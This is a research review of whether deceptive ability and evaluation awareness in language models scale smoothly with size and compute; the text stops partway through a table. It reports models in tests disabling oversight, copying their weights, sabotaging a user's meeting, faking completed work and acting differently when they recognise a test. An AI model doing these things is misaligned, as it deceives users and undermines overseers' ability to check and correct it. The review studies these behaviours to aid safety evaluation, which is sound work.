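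Adding a deception test to the table would take fairly little testing, since Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same forecasts as all 47. The models would probably have to be instruction-tuned, because base models are poor at following a scenario's instructions. This would make post-training a confounder again.

### What would count against smoothness

The clearest evidence against smooth emergence would be a lack of models with intermediate scores. Ruan and colleagues' table has 75 models with known compute, spanning 4.7 decades, or about 16 models per decade. If an ability takes a decade of compute to emerge, roughly 16 of them should score between 10% and 90%. If many models scored near zero, many scored near 100% and none scored in between, the ability would probably emerge over less than 0.2 decades, since a wider transition would contain none of 16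 evenly scattered models per decade less than 5% of the time. Twelve models would be far too few for this test. The test doesn't assume a logistic curve, and differences in efficiency can't produce intermediate scores for an ability that emerges abruptly, because they only change the compute at which a model gains it. Averaging over many subtasks could still produce intermediate scores, so testers would need to check each subtask separately.

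Failed forecasts would also be evidence of abrupt emergence. If curves fitted to weak models repeatedly came out too low for stronger ones, in several unrelated families, the ability would not have been predictable from the weak models. Failure in just one family would point to a new recipe instead. Zhang and colleagues expect a new recipe to show up this way, with more models than expected above the old boundary. If a dimension were missing, models with the same equivalent compute would get very different scores, and no single threshold would separate those that have the ability from those that lack it.

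## What deception and evaluation-awareness tests show across models

The pooled studies contain no test of deception, so the evidence has to come from researchers who have run such tests on several models. Some compared successive frontier models, while others tested open-weight models of many sizes and got conflicting results.

### Claims from frontier models

In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), Hagendorff makes the best-known claim, that newer models do better on deception tasks. Wu, Du and colleagues describe in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) how he added phrases such as "you want to achieve X" to induce false recommendations in tasks such as "Burglar Bill".

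To pass such a test, a model has to follow a short story, adopt the goal in the prompt and work out that a false answer would help achieve it. Post-training improves the first two skills, whether or not it improves the third. Newer models' training data probably also includes more text about these puzzles, which come from psychology. A useful check is to change the goal so that a true answer helps achieve it. A model that fails this version too has trouble with stories or instructions, so its failure on the original is not evidence that it can't deceive.

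Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for scheming, ran controlled tests on frontier models in December 2024. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in these tests tried to disable their oversight or copy what they took to be their own weights to another server, and hid this when developers questioned them. In 2025 Apollo reported that more capable models scheme more.

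That is not a scaling result, because the more capable models are also mostly newer, and developers have trained them much more heavily to use tools and to reason at length before acting. A model that can't operate a file system can't copy its weights, even if it is inclined to. Counting attempts separately from successes helps, because a failed attempt can show the propensity without the ability. But a model has to notice an opportunity before it can attempt anything, so even the attempt rate depends partly on ability.

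Comparisons between generations also have to allow for differences among models of the same generation. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested seven models current in spring 2025. The team explicitly told the models to act stealthily or get around restrictions, so the results measure ability rather than propensity. In each of eleven situational awareness tests, a model working on a simulated computer had to discover a hidden restriction and change its own settings to get past it. On four of these tests, no model ever succeeded. The table gives the success rates, over about 50 attempts each, on the three tests that every model solved at least once.

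| Model | Re-enable a disabled tool | Find an earlier answer in its own logs | Open a blocked directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 14% | 32% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 18% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 70% | 34% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 73% | 90% |

Scores on the directory test run from 2% to 90%. If o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been successive flagships from one developer, the difference between their scores would look like a clear case of abrupt emergence. The order of the models also changes from test to test. Some of this variation comes from elicitation, since Phuong and colleagues tuned their prompts only for the Gemini models and are less confident in the other results. When they told models about the relevant settings, success rates rose sharply.

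Partial scores can reveal differences in ability that pass rates miss, as in one of the five stealth tests. The model sorts a user's email and secretly tries to make the user miss a meeting without leaving evidence. Five models failed all 50 or so of their attempts, but most of them consistently found the important email, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o worked out that they should delete it. None faked a reply or cleaned the log. On a 100-point scale that gave credit for such steps, the five scored between 9 and 19, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computation on each answer, scored 65. The best human participants averaged 76, though there were only five of them. If the two Gemini models had come out a year apart, the higher score would look like a new generation's ability, but inference compute could account for much of the rise.

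Phuong and colleagues use the results to argue that current models could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument covers a model "and its immediate successors" as long as the model passes fewer than nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. The best models passed three situational-awareness tests and two stealth tests. Extending the argument to an untested successor assumes that these abilities emerge smoothly enough that the next release won't reach both thresholds.

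Results from later Gemini models could test that assumption, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now lists stealth and situational awareness as a capability level to track. But few details have been published. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in its machine-learning research and misalignment tests but didn't elaborate.

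### A proposed scaling law

Researchers have more data across model sizes on evaluation awareness than on lying itself, because they can look for it inside any open-weight model without setting up a situation that tempts the model to deceive. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report a power law covering 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They think it could forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. In a power law, a score d grows with the number of parameters N as

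d = c·N^k

where c and k are constants.

The score comes from a linear probe, a simple detector applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Chaudhary and colleagues began with 203 artificial examples that contrast a test with real use. At every layer of the model (a stage in its processing), they subtracted the average activations for real use from the average for tests, which gives a direction that should point from "real use" toward "test". Then they ran 400 different prompts through the model and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along that direction. AUROC measures how well these measurements separate the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For each model, they kept the layer whose AUROC was farthest from 0.5 and used the gap between that AUROC and 0.5 as d.

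The law seems to be based on fewer than 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the main analysis and name ten others: five Gemma 3 models from Google, two Phi-3 models from Microsoft, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The count of 15 may include the Qwen models. Half of the ten come from one family, and only Llama 3.1 70B has more than 27 billion parameters, so that model largely determines the upper end of the curve.

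Chaudhary and colleagues say they excluded Qwen because of its "anomalous awareness patterns", which they link to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Their appendix shows that evaluation awareness in Qwen does not rise with model size, contrary to their hypothesis. Excluding Qwen is reasonable if its scores are contaminated. If they are not, the team removed the family that contradicted the law, and the law describes only the remaining families.

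The text gives no value for the exponent k and no measure of fit, and the main figure shows a smoothed trend line. Even with a fitted exponent, it would be hard to tell a power law from other gentle curves. If d doubled from 0.15 at 1 billion parameters to 0.30 at 70 billion, the exponent would be ln 2 / ln 70, or about 0.16. At about 8.4 billion parameters, halfway between the two sizes on a logarithmic axis, the power law would predict 0.212, while a straight line against the logarithm of size would predict 0.225. With 400 test prompts, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026, twice the difference between the two predictions. The power law also can't continue for long, because d can't exceed 0.5, a limit it would reach in this example at about 1.6 trillion parameters.

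Elicitation affects these results too, even though nobody asks the model a question. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the standard text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two, so a model's height on the plot can depend on the template used.

### Denser sampling within families

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families with the same type of probe and the same 400 prompts. It is a single-author workshop paper, but it covers six sizes of Qwen 2.5. For each model, the table gives the probe's highest AUROC across layers and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. Guessing would get 50% on the direct question, with a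 standard error of 2.5 points.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49% |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

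As the models get larger, Qwen's probe score rises, falls and partly recovers, while Gemma's falls throughout. Qwen's 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models have the highest probe scores in the family but answer the direct question no better than chance. The drop in probe score between 3 and 7 billion parameters is nearly three times the standard error of a difference between two such scores, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't fully explain it. The recovery at 14 billion is less than twice that error, so the choice of prompts could explain it.

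Two model sizes would be a poor guide to the Qwen curve, because 7 of the 15 possible pairs of sizes show a rise and 8 show a fall. Chaudhary and colleagues had only two sizes each for Phi-3 and Llama 3.1.

Manek reasonably concludes that these results do not support a universal power law. But the results don't show that Chaudhary and colleagues measured their own models wrongly, because Manek did not retest any model named in their fit. The two papers overlap only on Qwen 2.5, where both find that the score doesn't rise steadily with size.

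The papers also score the probes differently. Manek takes the layer with the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues take the one whose AUROC is farthest from 0.5. Converting Manek's figures to distances would not change the pattern, because they are above 0.5 and the conversion only subtracts 0.5 from each. But the two rules can pick different layers when a probe separates the prompts the wrong way around. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 has a distance of 0.3, so it could be the best layer for Chaudhary and colleagues, but Manek's rule would not select it.

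Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorized the test, since the earlier evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the 11 models came close to reproducing the rest. The test questions were also harder for every model to predict than similar questions from the same dataset, whereas memorization would have made them easier. Manek concedes that a model could still have learned what AI tests look like from general reading. Even so, the results weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

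Manek's main finding is that the best layer for the probe moves from late to early as models get larger. In Qwen, it is about 96% of the way through the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2% of the way through the 14-billion one. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models recognize a test sooner and more abstractly. A plainer explanation is that the 14-billion model's score of 0.754 reflects only which words the prompts contain. That model has 48 layers, so 2% of the way through is the first layer, and Manek reads the activations as they enter each layer. At that point the model has not yet processed the prompt, and each word has only its fixed starting representation. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found that the best layer in Gemma 3 27B, the second-largest model they name in their fit, was the third.

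### Size against instruction tuning

The broadest set of measurements comes from Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, who studied 37 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, counting a base model and its instruction-tuned version separately. They repeated the probe test on most of them, using a subset of the same prompts. These are the best-layer scores for the instruction-tuned versions, in order of size:

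| Family | Parameters, in billions | Best probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.86, 0.70 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.68 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 |

Scores rise clearly with model size only in the Gemma 3 family, which supplies half of the named models in Chaudhary and colleagues' fit. The rise is confined to the instruction-tuned versions, while the base models score 0.76, 0.77 and 0.70. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters has the highest score in the table, but Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning larger ones, so they aren't a clean comparison of sizes.

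For the two Llama 3.2 models, Nayan and colleagues got nearly the same probe scores as Manek. For Gemma 2, they used the same method as Manek but found that scores rose between 2 and 9 billion parameters, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, whereas Manek found that they fell. Switching on Qwen3's thinking mode, which leaves the weights unchanged, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.73 to 0.78, more than the difference between Qwen3's smallest and largest models.

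The simple probe may also be a poor measure of how much a model has represented internally. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.71 at best, while a different probe that Nayan and colleagues trained directly on some of the test prompts scored 0.996 on held-out prompts. The trained probe may have learned differences in style or topic that have little to do with testing. But a gap this large suggests that the trend lines in these papers partly reflect how well a direction built from 203 artificial examples carries over to other prompts.

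Nayan and colleagues also tested behavior. They gave the 37 models 500 chat transcripts and had them judge which came from tests. Of the 37, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models, the score rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, with no change in size. Dividing one by the other gives the increase in size that would have the same effect as tuning:

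- smallest tuning effect: 10^(0.05 / 0.07) = 10^0.71 ≈ 5 times the parameters
- largest tuning effect: 10^(0.17 / 0.07) = 10^2.43 ≈ 270 times the parameters

The models span only a 64-fold range in size, so the larger figure is an extrapolation. On the average trend, going from the smallest model to the largest would raise the score less than tuning did for Gemma 2 9B. That model scored 0.676 after tuning, so its base version must have scored about 0.51, which is chance. If a developer had released the two versions a year apart, evaluation awareness would have appeared to emerge abruptly at a single size.

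The trend with size is too shallow to look like abrupt emergence. Scores rise by 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, so going from chance to a perfect score would take about seven such increases. Nayan and colleagues find that models with 2 billion parameters or fewer score near chance, but larger models are only moderately better, so there is no sign of a leap above that size.

Some of the rise in test-recognition scores with model size and tuning comes from recognizing a format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could appear as either benchmark questions or casual text, so format alone didn't reveal which was which. On these prompts, the scores of two instruction-tuned models fell, from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models had mostly been labeling anything that looked like a benchmark as a test.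 The best score on these prompts was 0.622, from a Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters. Format recognition still matters for oversight because real safety tests often have a recognizable format, but it is easier to defeat because evaluators can change the format.

These measures don't even rank the models consistently. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. For instance, a model's score at classifying transcripts did not predict its probe score (the rank correlation was −0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Researchers may therefore find a separate curve against model size for each thing they measure, rather than a single curve for evaluation awareness.

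### Deceptive behavior and size

Researchers have fewer results on deceptive behavior itself. Wu and colleagues tested 16 models with logic puzzles that give no reason to lie. Each puzzle lists which people can contact which others, states that contacts pass along a chain, and asks whether the first person can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the right answer is no. After the model answers, they ask about a shorter stretch of the chain that includes the missing link. Their behavior score is how often a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. They interpret this pattern as the model contradicting its own knowledge. A second score, for intention, measures whether a model's errors consistently favor inventing links or denying them.

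Among the open models, larger size was weakly correlated with lower scores for both behavior and intention (R² of about 0.34 and 0.36). The paper lists eight open models of known size. With eight points, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight if size had no effect. Size is also ambiguous, since some of the eight, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

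This score may also fall for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Larger models are better at long chains of logic, and a model that gets the long question right can't contradict itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a high behavior score could reflect guessing on questions that are too hard, so they pair it with the intention score. The difficulty of the puzzle also affects which models look deceptive. Weaker models such as Microsoft's phi-4 began to show the pattern in puzzles with 5 people, and stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 20. Tests with only short puzzles would therefore suggest that deception disappears as models become more capable, although strong models show it too on longer puzzles. Scores also changed in different directions between versions, falling from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 but rising on both deception measures from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

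Xu and colleagues tested nine recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The versions in each pair differed only in that one, the "induced" version, added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a reward for good results or a reviewer who checks only whether the paperwork is complete. Some tools were designed to fail, so a model could honestly report the failure or pretend that the work was done. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged the transcripts and agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100. The table compares a lighter and a stronger model from each of three developers.

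| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Coding, neutral | Coding, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% | 78.4% | 7.2% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 4.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 45.5% | 11.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 66.6% | 13.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 20.4% | 64.4% |

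On induced coding tasks, DeepSeek's stronger model deceived half as often as its lighter one, OpenAI's slightly more often and Anthropic's more than twice as often. On induced tool-use tasks, the rate barely changed from the lighter to the stronger model at DeepSeek and fell by almost half at Anthropic. Xu and colleagues also compared all nine models' deception rates with their scores on a capability benchmark close to each kind of task, rather than with model size. More capable models generally deceived less in tool use and slightly more in coding. In a third kind of task, long projects with several updates, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time under inducement, which is too close to the ceiling for the test to show any effect of capability.

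Deception rates often differ more between neutral and induced tasks than between models. In the long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral tasks and in almost all of the induced ones. It can therefore appear to be among the most honest models or the least honest, depending on which condition a tester chooses.

### Why propensity need not follow ability

If deception were just another ability, these rates should rise with capability, quickly or slowly. They don't do so consistently, and part of the reason is that a measured rate of deception combines several things that can move in different directions. As a rough model,

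measured rate = share of tasks with something to hide × share of those in which the model tries to hide it × share of attempts that the tester notices

Suppose a weak model fails 60% of its tasks, conceals half of the failures and gets caught every time. Its measured rate of deception is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 30%. A stronger model fails only 20% of its tasks but conceals 90% of the failures, and the tester catches 80% of those concealments. Its measured rate is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 14%. The stronger model looks about half as deceptive, although it is nearly twice as likely to hide a failure and less likely to be caught. Testers can control the failure rate by making tools fail on purpose, as Xu and colleagues did in some of their tasks. The detection rate is harder to control, because testers can't count the lies they miss.

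A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its measured propensity would fall as it got better at spotting tests. Nayan and colleagues found some sign of such an effect with harmful requests. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, 35 open models complied less often, by 4.8 percentage points on average. Oddly, telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, by 5.8 points. The models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected by such framing, with a rank correlation of −0.79 that remained after controlling for size. The study measured compliance with harmful requests, not lying, and included only models of up to 32 billion parameters.

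Training can also lower a model's propensity to deceive while its ability to deceive rises. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a single incentive to deceive in tool-use tasks, it deceived 58.7% of the time and refused 24.2% of the time. When they also added pressure, conflicting goals and a lack of checks, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose to 57.0%. Many of the transcripts contained safety warnings, so the model may have recognized the more blatant setups as manipulation and refused, as it was trained to do. Xu and colleagues tested only one model and added the conditions in only one order, but the model's weights, and so its ability to deceive, did not change between conditions.

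The most worrying model for an overseer is one that deceives well when told to but rarely does so otherwise. Detecting this requires two tests on the same models, one in which they are told to deceive, as in Google DeepMind's stealth tests, and one in which they can choose whether to. Results on one test could change smoothly across releases while results on the other jumped.

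## Families trained at many sizes by one recipe

Evaluation awareness rises with size in some open-weight families but not in others, and part of the difference may come from how developers made the models. Researchers often assume that the sizes within a family differ only in scale. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in many languages, groups its models by family and size to estimate the effect of scale while holding the architecture, pre-training data and tokenizer fixed. For many families, outsiders can't check the assumption that only scale differs, and for some it is wrong.

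*Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which contain only the finished model, from open-recipe releases, which also include the training data (or a way to rebuild it), the code and the detailed settings. With an open recipe, a researcher can check what changed between a small model and a large one.

### Small models made from large ones

Companies can make a good small model cheaply if they already have a large one. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that comes next in the text. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token, which gives it much more information per token. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models this way, but not the 27-billion-parameter one. Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B (pruning)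 and then training what was left, partly on the outputs of larger Llama models.

These methods can hide a steep climb. Suppose that ability follows the same one-decade logistic curve, that distillation helps a model as much as ten times the compute would, and that the developer distills only the two smaller models in a family of three. The tenfold figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure for any deception-relevant ability.

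| Compute relative to the midpoint | Score with ordinary training | Score if the two smaller models learn by distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 50% |
| about 1/3 | 10% | 90% |
| about 3 times | 90% | 90% |

With ordinary training, the score jumps from 10% to 90% between the two larger models. With distillation, those two models score the same, so the family's scores don't show that the ability would otherwise emerge between them. Conversely, a developer that saves its best methods for its largest model will make the rise look steeper than it is.

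Manek's probe scores for evaluation awareness fell as the Gemma 2 models got larger, and the fall could reflect Google's change of training method as well as the models' size. But distillation can't explain why Manek disagrees with Nayan and colleagues about the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, because both studies tested those two sizes.

Open data do not guarantee a single recipe either. Apertus, a family from Swiss universities, has 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with public data, code and training settings. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that both models began with 15 trillion tokens of text, after which the team trained the smaller one on about 4 trillion more and the larger one on about 2 trillion more. The smaller model also went through an extra stage of post-training on the project's published charter of values. If the larger model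 deceived people more often, the reason could be its size or the lack of that extra stage.

Outsiders at least know about these differences because the Apertus team published the recipe. The team also released copies of both models from several stages of post-training, so a researcher could avoid some of the differences, for example by comparing the two models before the charter training.

### Suites built for comparison

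Single-recipe suites are meant to avoid these problems. The best known is Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), designed for research rather than performance. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. The team also trained a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

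Biderman and colleagues kept the design the same at every size, even where they expected it to hurt the smaller models. All the models use a layer arrangement that other researchers had found harmful below 6 billion parameters, and all process the same number of tokens at each training step, although the usual advice was to use fewer for small models. The team was surprised that the small models did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

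The sizes are fairly close together. Not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary, the widest gap is 0.65 decades, between the two smallest models, and no gap above 300 million parameters is wider than 0.43. By comparison, the last gap in the GPT-3 family is 1.13 decades. Any rise in ability that spans more than 0.65 decades within the suite's range must therefore contain at least one model. The useful range is shorter, because the smallest models can do so little. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters for poor performance, which leaves six sizes spanning 1.6 decades.

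The Pythia models differ in little besides size. One exception is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The number of layers also doesn't rise steadily with size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24, so an ability that needs many layers might be weaker in the larger model.

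Even so, a suite like this can show a threshold that differences in training data can't explain. Biderman and colleagues found that in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task depended on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training text. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer showed little of this dependence. The models on both sides of the threshold were trained on the same text, though there were very few training runs at each size.

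OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project, and the group Open-sci have since released open-sci-ref, a suite for comparing datasets. They trained models of four sizes on eight public datasets and found that the datasets ranked in much the same order across sizes. Very few such suites exist for languages other than English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes one, Chinese-Pythia, with models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same Chinese collection of 30 billion tokens.

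Two suites from Marin, an open research project, vary compute instead of keeping the number of tokens fixed. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 small models on three datasets in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. Delphi, which Marin released in May 2026, reaches a much larger scale. The table compares the suites, with Apertus for contrast. The compute figures for Pythia, open-sci-ref and Apertus are 6 × parameters × tokens.

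| Suite | Sizes | Training compute, in FLOP | Public checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²² | 154 for each model | Public, in the same order for every size |
| open-sci-ref (2025) | 4, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²² | All saved checkpoints | 8 public datasets |
| Held and colleagues (2025) | 85 models on each of 3 datasets | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | Every model | 3 public datasets |
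| Delphi (2026) | 88 runs, up to 25 billion parameters | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ | Finished models and copies saved during training | Public, and anyone can rebuild the mixture |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 9 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁴ | Major stages | Public, but the recipe differs by size |

Big companies run such experiments too. While planning Llama 3, Meta trained 133 models at ten levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Outsiders have only the published charts, so they cannot test those models for deception. To analyze the series, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) had to use points that other researchers had digitized.

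### How Delphi works

Pythia shows the effect of adding parameters while keeping the training text the same. The smallest model was trained on about 16,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest on about 26. Companies training frontier models instead try to divide a limited amount of compute well between parameters and tokens.

Delphi copies this approach. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that takes a compute budget and returns the settings for a model. At each budget, the team trained several models that divided the compute differently between parameters and training tokens. With 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can be trained on about 50 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* has the same budget but 6.7 billion parameters, and was trained on only 7 billion tokens. The team could then find the split with the lowest loss at each budget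 and fit a curve through those points.

The grid also shows that "larger" can mean more parameters or more training compute. The 6.7-billion-parameter model above is about two thirds the size of *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, which was trained on 160 billion tokens and took 33 times as much compute. The two models would be close together on a plot against parameters but 1.5 orders of magnitude apart on a plot against compute.

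The recipe sets training parameters by formula instead of by hand, so that a badly chosen setting at one size doesn't cause a dip in the curve that looks like a threshold. One formula lowers the learning rate as training gets longer, by a factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, the factor is about 0.19. In their earlier suite, Held and colleagues found that learning rates of 0.01 or more caused sudden spikes in the loss. They had to slow those runs down, and they suspect that some small models ended up poorly tuned.

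### The forecast and what it covers

Marin recorded a forecast of its largest run's final loss before that run finished. The forecast used only runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the final run took 10²³. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the prediction. Marin says the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run itself, but that ratio counts only a single run at the top of the fitted range. All 81 runs behind the fit together used more compute than that single run, though still less than a third of what the final run used.

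Marin published the forecast in advance and so couldn't adjust the formula to the result. That makes this much better evidence than a curve fitted afterward, but it is still one run. Delphi has six other large runs that the fit did not use, three at 10²¹ FLOP and three at 10²², and runs of the same size differ only in their seeds. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Marin's forecasts missed by an average of 0.018 nats (the usual unit of loss) over all seven runs. On a loss of 2 nats, that would be an error of 0.9%, which is good but less striking than 0.2%.

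The choice of formula made a large difference. *Meta Models* fitted a standard scaling law, the kind DeepMind used for Chinchilla, to the same 81 runs, and its predictions for the seven large ones were off by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times Marin's error. *Ambiguous Fits* uses the same runs to study how very different laws can fit the data almost equally well. If this is a problem for loss, which is the smoothest quantity measured in language models, it will be worse for abilities.

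### From loss to a single ability

Accurate forecasts of the loss are weak evidence about any one ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and gaining it cuts a model's loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00005 nats. Marin's typical error on the large runs was more than 350 times that size, so the forecast would look equally good whether the model gained the ability suddenly, gradually or never. For the drop to be as large as the forecast's error, the ability would have to matter for about one token in 275.

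Marin tries to forecast benchmark scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, in two steps. First, a scaling law uses compute to predict a "soft" score, such as the probability a model gives to each possible answer. Then an S-shaped curve, fitted to other developers' models, converts the soft score into accuracy, much as Ruan and colleagues did with their pooled models.

Marin's notes on the models give the error in the loss forecast but not in these benchmark forecasts, where there is reason to expect larger errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, finds that errors in the two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy, tend to compound. On models of up to 17 billion parameters, predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better than the two-step method.

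The prompt format also affects how smoothly performance appears to change with scale. Held and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their models' MMLU loss was due to scale under three formats. Scale explained 28% of the variation when the models had to give only the letter of the answer. It explained 68% when they had to give the full answer without seeing the options, but the best accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. When the models saw the options and had to give both the letter and the answer, scale explained 61%, with almost no loss of accuracy. MMLU scaled smoothly in this combined format, although other researchers had listed it as a test with unpredictable jumps.

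Delphi has a more basic limitation for observing how an ability emerges. Marin warns that below about 10²¹ FLOP, accuracy stays near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve. All 81 of the smaller runs are below that level, so on an accuracy test the climb has to show up in the seven large runs, which sit at only three levels of compute, each a decade (a factor of ten) apart. If an ability climbs from 10% to 90% over one decade, only one of these levels is likely to fall on the climb. If it climbs over a third of a decade, there is a two-in-three chance that none will. For abilities like these, Delphi has the same spacing problem as the released models.

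The soft scores avoid the floor, and they are the best reason to use a suite like this. But the S-shaped conversion, like the curves fitted to pooled models, can never show a true step. The conversion also needs a pool of other models with known scores on both measures, and no such pool exists for most deception-relevant abilities.

### Risky answers across 255 models

Held and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of how deception changes with scale. They trained 85 models on each of three datasets: CommonPile (only public-domain and openly licensed text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages), and Nemotron-CC (web pages mixed with synthetic rewordings of them). At each compute budget, they selected the model with the best split between parameters and tokens.

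They were interested in how gaps between scores change with scale. If the error on a task falls as a power of compute F, so that E = αF^(−β), then the ratio of the errors on two tasks is also a power law:

E₁ / E₂ = γF^(Δβ)

Here γ is the ratio of the two starting levels, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. As compute grows, the first task catches up if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if it is positive.

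Held and colleagues applied this to a collection of questions, mostly written by language models, that Anthropic published in 2023. The questions are divided into sets, each about one tendency, and the score is the average probability that a model gives to the answer that matches the risky behavior. They grouped some of these sets into five clusters. The Scheming cluster has six sets, including one on whether the model is willing to deceive a user for the user's own good and one on whether it would rather get high ratings for being helpful, honest and harmless than really be so. The Incorrigibility cluster covers resistance to shutdown, changes of goal and human oversight. The other clusters are Influence, Self-Replication and Self-Improvement.

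The risky answers in these last three clusters became more likely as compute grew, on all three datasets. The table gives the slopes for Scheming and Incorrigibility, in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training data | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
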